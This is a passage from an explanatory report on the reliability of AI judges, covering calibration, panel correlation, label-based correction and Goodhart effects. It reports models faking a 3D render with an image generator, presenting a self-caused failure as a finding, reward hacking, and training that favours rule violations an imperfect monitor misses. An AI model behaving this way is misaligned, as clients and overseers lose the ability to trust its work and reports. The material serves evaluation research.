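People accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while the judge accepted 43. Even if those 43 included all 15, the judge wrongly accepted at least 28. By the same reasoning, at least 25 of the 45 deliverables it accepted from Claude Opus 4.8 were unacceptable. A client who trusted the judge would have received unacceptable work more than half the time. At other reasonable thresholds, the judge still overestimated GPT-5.5 about threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times.

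The calibration had only made the totals match. If the four earlier systems each attempted every project, 3.3% comes to about 32 acceptable deliverables out of 960. A judge could have matched that rate by passing 32 unacceptable deliverables and rejecting everything else. The real judge was surely more accurate than that, but the matching rates don't show by how much. Thirty-two acceptable deliverables, spread over many kinds of project, are also few examples to learn from.

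The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. (With five models, swapping one neighbouring pair gives 0.90.) The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress, but can't replace people in measuring what a model can do.

Even the relative progress needs some caution, because a ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps between systems. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded about two and a half times as often as the earlier systems by the human figures, but about six times as often by the judge's. People also found it a third more successful than GPT-5.5, while the judge rated the two almost equal. The judge could help someone choose which model to try first, but not decide whether to stop employing a designer.

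### The faked bathroom

In one project, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted an accurate floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A designer would normally build a 3D model of the room and render the pictures from it, so that they show the actual design. GPT-5.5 delivered a misshapen 3D model with no surface textures, but its picture of the bathroom looked good because it came from an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D project and look at the geometry.

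The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed mainly because proper grading requires operating professional software competently, which today's agents are worst at. The judge therefore has the same weakness as the systems it grades.

This explains why the judge passes bad work, but not why it was so much more lenient with newer models, since it was presumably just as clumsy with the older systems' files. The likely reason is that older systems' failures were easier to see. In GDPval, for instance, more than half of GPT-5's PDF files had black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to check how its pages looked. A judge can see that fault without specialist software. Once a model stops making mistakes like this, the remaining faults are more often inside the files, where the judge doesn't look. A threshold that is right for visibly flawed work would then be too low for work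 that looks finished.

The way the newer models worked may have contributed too. In the Center's current set-up, an AI critic reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the worker revises it until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center found this improves the work. But a deliverable that one AI reviewer has approved is probably more likely to be approved by another, whether or not a client would accept it.

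If the Center's diagnosis is right, judges should wrongly accept fewer deliverables as models get better at using software. The improvement should be largest in fields such as 3D design and video, where work can't be judged from a still picture, and smaller for written documents. For example, a judge that could reliably open the bathroom project would immediately see that the 3D model is misshapen.

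But the same skill would also improve the work, making the remaining faults harder to find. Another project asked for a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs were rounded in a way the Center considers low-effort and unprofessional. A judge needs software skills to see the prongs up close. It also needs to know what jewellers and their customers expect in order to recognize that the prongs aren't good enough.

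Better software skills would remove one cause of false acceptances, but an old threshold could still be unsafe for a new model. People would have to grade some of the new model's work to find out.

### Epoch AI's own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's staff graded models' work by hand. The tasks were a regular part of the staff's own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, so they were well placed to judge whether the work served its purpose. They applied the standards that Epoch expects of its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

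Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise every one of these pieces if an employee submitted it. A model can also score well on the easier items and miss the one that matters. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge that read only the write-up would have seen a clear and interesting result.

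A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

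These averages leave out some of AI's successes. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But the November study also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If Epoch had used them as judges, they could have favoured work that its staff would have sent back.

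### Judges that favour their own work

Researchers call this self-preference. It is hard to measure because a strong model that rates its own work highly may be right. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the nine systems tested. It came first, with 11 papers free of violations against six for the runner-up, but its own verdicts can't show whether it deserved to win. Epoch's result is more informative because people had separately assessed the work.

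Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. But in Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026), models trained to have different characters rated the same stories and favoured those from their own model family only slightly. The preference may be different for other kinds of work, and even a slight one could decide a close comparison.

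According to Li and colleagues, AI judges may also favour the first answer of a pair, longer answers, or fluent writing with weak reasoning. Evaluators can reduce these biases by randomising the order of answers, controlling for length, repeating the judgement and hiding which model wrote each answer. Hiding the model's identity works imperfectly even with human graders. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Using a judge from a different company than the model being graded avoids the most direct form of self-preference, and panels of judges or statistical corrections based on human labels can reduce what remains.

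### Whether the judge responds to quality

A judge could be free of all these biases and still not measure what it is supposed to. A bathroom scale stuck at 70 kg is not biased by your clothes, but it shows the same weight for everyone. "Construct" is social scientists' term for the quality an instrument is meant to measure, and an instrument has construct validity if its readings depend on that quality.

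Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this into a test with two parts. They edit a piece of text and see whether the judge changes its verdict:

- *S* is the share of harmless edits, such as a change of format, after which the verdict stays the same.
- *R* is the share of edits that alter the quality in question after which the verdict changes.

A valid judge scores close to 1 on both. The stuck scale has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, and a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have an *S* of 0 and an *R* of 1. Either score can be high or low regardless of the other, so showing that a judge is consistent doesn't show that it detects anything. Earlier research on judges mostly measured consistency.

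Chen and colleagues applied the test to whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For example, the original claim might be that a method may improve performance in one river basin. An edit can widen the claim to all basins, or strengthen it without widening it, by deleting "may" or adding that the improvement is substantial and consistent. Three people who didn't know which version was the original judged whether each edit made the claim overreach, and an edit counted only if most of them agreed.

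Across seven judges and four subject areas, *S* averaged 0.945 and *R* averaged 0.319. The judges almost always kept their verdict after harmless edits, as they should, but they also kept it after about two-thirds of the edits that made a claim overreach. They changed their verdict for 44.5% of edits that widened a claim, such as from "this basin" to "all basins", but for only 21% of edits that strengthened a claim by removing a hedge such as "may". All seven judges were worse at detecting stronger claims than wider ones.

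These figures depend partly on the threshold. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set the threshold so that judges kept their verdict after at least 90% of harmless edits. With a more sensitive threshold, the judges would catch more overreaching claims but also react to more harmless edits. The edits were also very small. Judges might be better at spotting a badly overstated report, but even one missing "may" can matter a good deal to someone about to act on a report.

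Such a weakness can go unnoticed because judges can agree with human labels for the wrong reasons. Chen and colleagues used surface features alone to predict five public sets of labels that researchers use to validate judges, and got 55% to 67% right. They correctly predicted 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, so a judge could agree with about two-thirds of those votes without considering content.

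The labels are hard to fix, as the example of answer length shows. RewardBench's designers, who built another of the five sets, tried to remove the advantage of long answers by making sure that the correct answer in a pair was no longer than the incorrect one. As a result, a judge that always picked the shorter answer would be right in 59.7% of pairs, which is better than chance. The judges may have improved more than the labels on length bias. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements that found hardly any bias towards longer answers.

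The furniture company could run the same kind of test on its own judge. It would take a good report and delete the sentence that mentions the 21 days when the Leeds shop was closed. The judge's verdict should get worse. If the company instead moves the Bristol figures to another page, the verdict should stay the same.

A person has to check the edits, because AI models can't be relied on to write harmless ones. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences without changing their meaning, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. People saw a change of meaning in about two-thirds of one batch of 46 padded or elaborated sentences. Rewriting the model's instructions three times didn't solve the problem, but a simple script that rejected phrases on a fixed list cut the share to 11%.

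## Combining AI judges and correcting them with human labels

Two methods are commonly used to get better results from unreliable AI judges. One is to take a majority vote of several judges, so that the others can outvote one that makes a mistake. The other is to have people grade a sample of the work and use their labels to correct a judge's results. Both ideas are much older than AI, and the mathematics behind them shows when they work.

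### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between a right answer and a wrong one, each voter is right with the same probability *p* above one half, and their mistakes are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and almost certain to be right in a large enough one.

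With three voters, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has the probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For judges that are right 70% of the time, this comes to 78%. Nine such judges would be right 90% of the time.

When *p* is below one half, adding judges makes the majority vote less accurate. The judges that Chen and colleagues tested detected only 21% of the edits that strengthened a scientific claim. A majority of nine such judges, voting independently, would detect about 2%.

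Judges are independent if one judge's mistake on a report doesn't make another judge's mistake on it more likely. Nine copies of the same judge that always vote alike are no better than one. Even models from different companies can make the same mistakes, because they learn from similar text and often see the same incomplete evidence.

### Nine judges with two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent AI judges are of one another. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read two short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The main test used 1,000 pairs. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

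The nine judges were each right on 64% to 72% of the pairs. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right on about 94%. The real panel was right on 72.0%, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas we would expect fewer than one such pair if their errors were independent.

Judges might make the same mistakes simply because some questions are hard. To account for this, Kohli grouped the pairs by how much people had disagreed about them. Three levels of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between 94% and 72%, and ten levels explained 13.5%. But questions that divide people aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for models, so difficulty may explain more of the gap.

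The correlation between judges' mistakes can be converted into a number of "effective votes". Record each judge's verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If each of these values has variance *v*, and the average correlation between pairs of judges is *r*, the average over *k* judges has variance

*v* × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

The average over *n* independent judges has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally steady:

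n_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Five judges would have 1.95, and a hundred would have only 2.52. The number can't exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the average correlation, so the limit here is about 2.6 however large the panel. Reducing the correlation would help more than adding judges. If it fell to 0.20, the same nine judges would have 3.5 effective votes.

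Using models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. It averaged 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 within a family, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike, and the panel's effective votes fell to 1.94.

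Giving more accurate judges more weight hardly helped either, raising the panel's accuracy on the main test from 72.0% to 72.2%. On two other sets of language questions and a set of paired chatbot answers, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

The panel still has some value, because a company can't know which judge is best without human labels. Judges in the main test were right about 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel's vote was about 4.5 points more accurate than picking a judge at random.

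The judges tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, so about one unanimous verdict in 11 was wrong. If their errors had been independent, about one in 5,000 would have been wrong.

People's mistakes were correlated too. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing ten of the hundred human labels available for each item, and found between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the set of questions. That is about twice as many as the AI panel had, but far fewer than ten. The comparison may overstate people's advantage, since the human majority defined the right answer.

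The questions were all short, with a fixed set of answers, and several of the models are no longer current. Kohli notes that the correlation could differ for code review or open-ended work. The correlation could easily be higher when all the judges lack the same fact, as with the Leeds report.

### Panels also need human labels

A company that uses a panel has to turn the judges' votes into a verdict. It could count the votes, or it could look up how often work with the same pattern of votes turned out to be good. The second method can reveal, for example, that two judges are reliable only when they agree. But seven judges that each pass or fail a report can produce 128 patterns, and an eighth judge doubles the number. With 200 human labels, many patterns would have one label or none.

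In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) tested simple ways of combining judges' votes against full tables of vote patterns, using seven judges, four public datasets and various numbers of labels. The simple methods had a lower average squared error in 16 of 20 cases, but the difference was statistically clear in only 11 of the 20.

The full table did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on the combination of six judges' outputs. Its squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover the patterns. An extra judge can therefore add information that a company has too few labels to use.

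### Correcting a judge's pass rate

The other remedy is to keep one judge and measure how often it makes each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of good work the judge accepts. Specificity is the share of bad work it rejects, so the false acceptance rate is 1 − specificity.

Let *θ* be the true share of good work. The judge passes some good work and wrongly passes some bad work, so its pass rate is

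pass rate = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with *θ* gives

pass rate = *θ* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the formula for AI judges.

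In the earlier example of the furniture company's 100 reports, the judge passed 85 of the 88 useful ones and nine of the 12 useless ones. Its sensitivity is therefore 85/88, or 0.966, and its specificity is 3/12, or 0.25. Suppose the judge then grades 1,000 new reports and passes 90%. The formula gives

(0.90 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.966 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.69

so only about 69% of the new reports are useful. The pass rate fell by four points from the original 94%, but the estimated share of useful reports fell by about 19 points. The formula magnifies every change in the pass rate because it divides by 0.216, a number that would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts had nothing to do with quality.

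The correction also magnifies errors in the labels. The specificity of 0.25 comes from 12 useless reports, of which the judge failed three. If it had failed two, the estimate would have been 50% instead of 69%, and if it had failed four, the estimate would have been 78%.

Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval that accounts for both samples. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers, using a tenth of the human votes to correct an AI judge. The correction reduced the average error for all six chatbots they studied. But the 95% confidence intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate closely matched systems.

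A company that has paid for human labels could also estimate quality from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate, assuming it can grade unlimited work. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the work is good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons.

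The same uncertainty affects decisions about whether a system is safe to release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to certify that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, while keeping the chance of certifying a model that doesn't meet the limit at about 5%.

Suppose the limit on a model's failure rate is 25%. People label 100 outputs and find ten failures, and the judge flags nine of those ten and also nine of the 90 sound outputs. For a model right at the limit, the judge would flag 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30%, of outputs. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, 10,000 verdicts would be enough to certify a model with fewer than about 29% flagged. Because the error rates come from only 100 labels, the method requires fewer than about 24%. That corresponds to a true failure rate of about 18%, so the method would reject many models within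 the limit. Grading more outputs with the judge would hardly help, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

### When the judge's error rates change

The formula still works if the share of good work changes, because that share is what it estimates. But it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and these may change when a new model does the work.

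The Remote Labor Index judge shows what can happen. The Center for AI Safety hasn't published its sensitivity, so suppose, as an illustration, that it accepted 90% of acceptable work from every system. The published acceptance rates then imply these false acceptance rates:

| | People accepted | Judge accepted | Implied false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% | about 0% |
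| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | about 12% |

Correcting GPT-5.5's result with the error rates from the earlier systems would give 0.179 / 0.9, or about 20%. That is further from the true 6.25% than the uncorrected 17.9%, because the correction would account for good work that the judge rejected but not for bad work that it accepted.

The exact figures depend on the assumed 90% sensitivity, but at any sensitivity the judge's false acceptance rate rose from at most about 3% on the earlier systems to at least 12% on GPT-5.5.

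A comparison between two models can also be reversed if the judge's error rates differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but in the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points lower. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened this apparent deficit to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). With a second judge, Gemma also appeared less accurate, by 21.8 points after correction.

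The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to help choose between the two models.

Fiedler recommends checking whether a judge marks both models equally well before using shared error rates to correct their scores. The shared correction can still mislead when the judge passes this check. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the check showed no clear difference in how well the judge marked them, but the correction put Gemma clearly behind.

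A different correction, prediction-powered inference, did better in these tests. It starts with the judge's pass rate on a large amount of work and subtracts the judge's average error on a labelled sample. In the furniture example, the judge passed 94 of the labelled reports and the head of the company found 88 useful, so the method would subtract six points. A refined version also gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative. In the biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

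This method needs labels from the batch of work it is correcting. If the company subtracted the old six points from the new pass rate of 90%, it would get 84%, but if the judge's sensitivity and specificity hadn't changed, the true share of useful reports would be 69%.

### How many human labels a judge can save

If every new model needs fresh labels, a judge is worth having only if it reduces the number needed. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on how much it can help. The limit applies to all unbiased methods, existing or future, meaning those whose estimates are right on average.

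The saving depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, an unbiased method can reduce the number of labels needed for a given precision by at most a fraction *ρ*². The furniture judge agrees with the head of the company 88% of the time, but its *ρ* is about 0.30, so it would save her at most about 9% of the labelling.

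Their main theorem is that *ρ*² is at most one half when the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it judges. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed.

A favourable example shows why. Suppose a model produces 1,000 pieces of work, of which 100 are bad. A judge flags all 100, but also flags 100 good ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, as often as the model produces good work. Half of its flags are false alarms, and *ρ*² is 0.44. Its flags are a poor basis for estimating how many pieces are bad, because it makes as many mistakes as there are bad pieces.

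The theorem assumes that each piece of work passes or fails, that people label a random sample, and that nothing is known about how the judge's accuracy varies across kinds of work. It concerns estimates of an overall success rate, so it doesn't limit how useful a judge can be for finding particular faults. Dorner and colleagues extended the theorem to judges that give graded scores, but only for prediction-powered inference.

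The limit matters most for new models, which may well be better than the judge. It applies equally when most work is bad, because swapping "pass" and "fail" in both the human and the judge's labels doesn't change the correlation between them. People rejected about 94% of GPT-5.5's deliverables on the Remote Labor Index, while the judge assessed at most 88% of them correctly. Even if the judge had accepted every deliverable that people accepted, it could have saved at most about 31% of the human labels.

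In the experiments, the savings were usually well below half. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. With pass-or-fail verdicts, it exceeded half only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The saving was slightly larger with graded scores, but still less than half when the judge was weaker than the model it graded.

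A judge can save more human labels when checking is much easier than doing the work. The LongDS-Bench judge, which only had to compare answers with a reference, was right far more often than the agents it graded. The published counts give a *ρ*² of about 0.75, so such a judge could save up to three-quarters of the labels. In general, if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum share of labels it can save rises from half to three-quarters.

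Companies can also train a specialised judge if they have plenty of past labels, or choose which work to label instead of sampling at random. When Dorner and colleagues divided the work into groups and sampled from each one, adding a judge rarely saved more than half the labels for leading models.

The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that accept a small bias in return for steadier estimates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the human labels to work out plausible ranges for the judge's error rates, then rule out estimates that would need rates outside those ranges. This lowered the squared error by up to about 9%, with larger gains when labels were scarce. If the ranges are wrong, the estimate will be wrong too.

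### Bias that comparisons cannot reveal

Some methods try to remove a judge's bias without any human labels. A common approach uses many comparisons between pairs of answers to estimate both how good each answer is and how much the judge favours longer or more elaborate ones. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the comparisons can't separate the quality of the answers from the judge's bias.

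In the usual model, the chance that a judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends on

(*θ*ₐ + *cx*ₐ) − (*θ*_b + *cx*_b)

where *θ* is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is plain, and *c* is the judge's bias towards elaborate answers. (A further term allows for a preference for whichever answer comes first, which swapping the order can reveal.)

Suppose an elaborate answer appears to the judge to have a quality of 5 and a plain one a quality of 4. If the judge has no bias, the elaborate answer is better. If *c* is 1, the two are equally good, and if *c* is 2, the plain one is better. The judge would give the same verdicts in all three cases, so having it compare these answers again could not show which case is true.

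Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. When they changed the assumed bias and adjusted the quality scores to compensate, the model fitted the data exactly as well as before, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

Software can still produce a "corrected" score, but only by adding an assumption, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average than plain ones. The correction helps when that assumption is true. On a collection of news summaries where people preferred longer ones, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

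A small number of trusted labels can show whether a correction is justified. Xu and colleagues applied a correction only if the corrected scores agreed with the trusted labels at least as well as the raw scores did. In their trials, no harmful correction passed this test when it used ten or more labelled comparisons. Even with 40, however, only 59% of the corrections that would have helped passed.

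The other solution is to show the judge plain and elaborate versions of the same answer. Both versions are equally good, so any consistent preference between them must be bias. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version every time when the content was equally good. This method doesn't require grading the answers, but someone still has to confirm that the elaboration adds nothing of value. In the sales report, a sentence about a shop's closing days might look like padding to anyone who didn't know what the report was for.

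The problem also varies between judges. Xu and colleagues tested 15 models and found that the cheaper ones were often biased towards elaborate answers. The strongest models showed little sign of this bias, though some of them were given very few tests.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

The methods so far estimate how good a whole body of work is. A client also wants to know whether a particular report is good, and a corrected average doesn't show which reports are bad. One solution is to let the AI judge decide the cases it is confident about and have people decide the rest.

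Kohli's panel shows how this might work. The nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 pairs, and the majority was right on only 63.1% of those. If people settled every disagreement correctly, the number of wrong answers would fall from 280 to 29, but they would have to read more than two-thirds of the pairs. The remaining 29 errors would be pairs on which all nine judges agreed on the wrong answer.

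A system can also use a single judge's confidence to decide when to pass a case to a person. Kohli describes one such system, Trust or Escalate, which offers a mathematical guarantee about agreement with people.

These methods can distort an overall score if it leaves out the difficult cases. Suppose a judge is confident about 700 of 1,000 reports, of which 90% are good, and unsure about 300, of which 40% are good. The true share of good reports is 75%, but a score based only on the confident cases would be 90%. Dorner and colleagues warn that letting a judge abstain can bias an evaluation in this way.

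Shen and colleagues avoid this by keeping every group in the total. They sort the work by the judge's confidence, measure the judge's error rates separately in each group, and weight the results by group size. They can also give a larger share of the human labelling to the groups with the most uncertain labels. Their method had up to about 30% lower squared error than the best alternative they tested, and the gains were again largest when labels were scarce.

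People still need to check some of the cases the judge scores with high confidence. If they check only the uncertain ones, they will miss any new kind of bad work that the judge passes with high confidence.

### How far calibration can be automated

Software can already do much of the work of establishing whether a checker is accurate, which the second degree of automation requires. It can apply the formulas, choose which reports people should read, and warn when a judge's verdicts have become less consistent. But all these corrections need labels from a source more reliable than the judge, and extra verdicts from the judge can't replace those labels.

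The strongest argument for further automation is that judges will become much more accurate than the models they check, which would raise Dorner and colleagues' limit. This could well happen for work that is easy to check, but a company would need new human labels to find out whether its judge had become that accurate.

A stronger AI model could supply some of the labels, as Xu and colleagues suggest for their trusted comparisons. This makes sense when people have already tested the stronger model on the same kind of work. Without that test, the company would be relying on two judges that may make the same mistakes. Using hurried or badly instructed people instead wouldn't solve the problem, since the theorem applies to any inaccurate source of labels.

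All of these formulas also treat the human label as the truth. If the head of the furniture company had labelled the Leeds report before anyone told her about the building work, she would have called it useful. The judge would have passed it too, and the calculation would have counted the judge as correct. To find the mistake, the company would have needed a label from someone who knew the shop had been closed.

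## What happens when work is optimised to pass its check

A company usually measures a checker's error rates on ordinary work. It may then use the checker to pick the best of many drafts, or a developer may train a model to pass the check. In both cases, the work that passes is no longer ordinary, so the old error rates may not apply to it. This may partly explain why the Remote Labor Index judge overestimated newer models so badly.

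The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### Choosing the best of 100 drafts

Suppose the furniture company asks an AI system for 100 drafts of its sales report, has an AI judge score them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. Each draft has a true quality *V*, and the judge makes an error *X*, so the score is

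*U* = *V* + *X*

Suppose quality and the judge's error are independent, and each follows a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge then overrates bad drafts as often as good ones. On ordinary drafts, it is right on average, and its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality.

The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 values from a normal curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft's expected score is 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Because quality and error have the same spread, each accounts on average for half of any score. The winner's expected quality is about 1.77, and the judge overrates it by the same amount on average.

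Choosing by score still helped, since a draft picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. A perfect judge would have found one with a quality of about 2.51. But taking the score at face value is dangerous. If a report needs a quality of 2 to be useful, a draft that scores 3.55 has only about a 37% chance of being good enough.

No draft was written to fool the judge. A high score is partly luck, and the company kept the draft with the highest score. A more accurate judge would reduce the problem. If the standard deviation of its errors were 0.5, the chosen draft would have an expected score of 2.80 and an expected quality of 2.24.

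### When a judge is occasionally very wrong

On a normal curve, very large errors almost never happen. Suppose instead that the judge also has a fault that adds 10 points to one draft in 1,000, regardless of quality. The expected results for the winning draft are then quite different:

| Number of drafts | Score without the fault | Quality without the fault | Score with the fault | Quality with the fault |
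|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |

When the check has the fault, choosing from 1,000 drafts instead of 100 nearly doubles the winning draft's score but makes the report worse. The company would probably not have noticed the fault beforehand, because it raises the average score of ordinary drafts by only 0.01, and a sample of 100 drafts would miss it about 90% of the time.

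The fault in this example adds a fixed amount, so a much larger search would eventually find good drafts among those it affects. Kwa and colleagues study errors that have no such limit. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means that

e^(*tx*) × P(*X* > *x*) → ∞ for every *t* > 0

They then ask what happens to the expected quality of work that scores above a threshold as the threshold rises. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed enough, independent of quality, and more prone to extremes than quality is, the expected quality falls back to the average for all work. A draft with an enormous score is then no better on average than one picked at random, because its score is most likely due to one enormous error. If large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, the expected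 quality keeps rising with the threshold.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, which score answers during training. The scores showed no sign of heavy tails on realistic text. But the models were fairly small, and Kwa and colleagues warn that errors in future reward models may be heavy-tailed. They also doubt that error and quality are independent in practice.

### From choosing work to training the worker

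In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This repeats the choice among drafts, and each round changes what the model produces in the next. If the grader scores a kind of answer too highly, it can become the model's usual answer, even if it first appeared only once in 1,000 attempts.

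Researchers call the result reward hacking, which *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) defines as optimising a reward signal at the expense of what its designer intended. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an early case, in which an AI agent earned a high score in a racing game without finishing the course.

Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the grader's errors are heavy-tailed. If one in every 1,000 of a model's answers is overrated by 1,000 points, its average score rises by one point. The other 999 answers stay the same, so the penalty is low, and the work is no better. Whether training finds such a solution depends on how it proceeds.

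Developers can also penalise rule-breaking directly. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for completing a task and loses 20 if caught. Within the rules, it completes half its tasks and averages 5 points. If it breaks them, it completes every task, and if the monitor catches 20% of violations, it averages 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 6 points, so training favours breaking the rules.

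A monitor that caught 30% of violations would lower that average to 4 points, and training would favour obeying the rules. But training can also make the agent better at avoiding detection. If the detection rate fell back to 20%, training would favour violations again. Baum therefore thinks better monitors help without solving the underlying problem. This is an argument about incentives, so it can't show how often real models behave this way.

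### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models put passing the check ahead of doing the task. It gives them programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so no program can satisfy both. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime.

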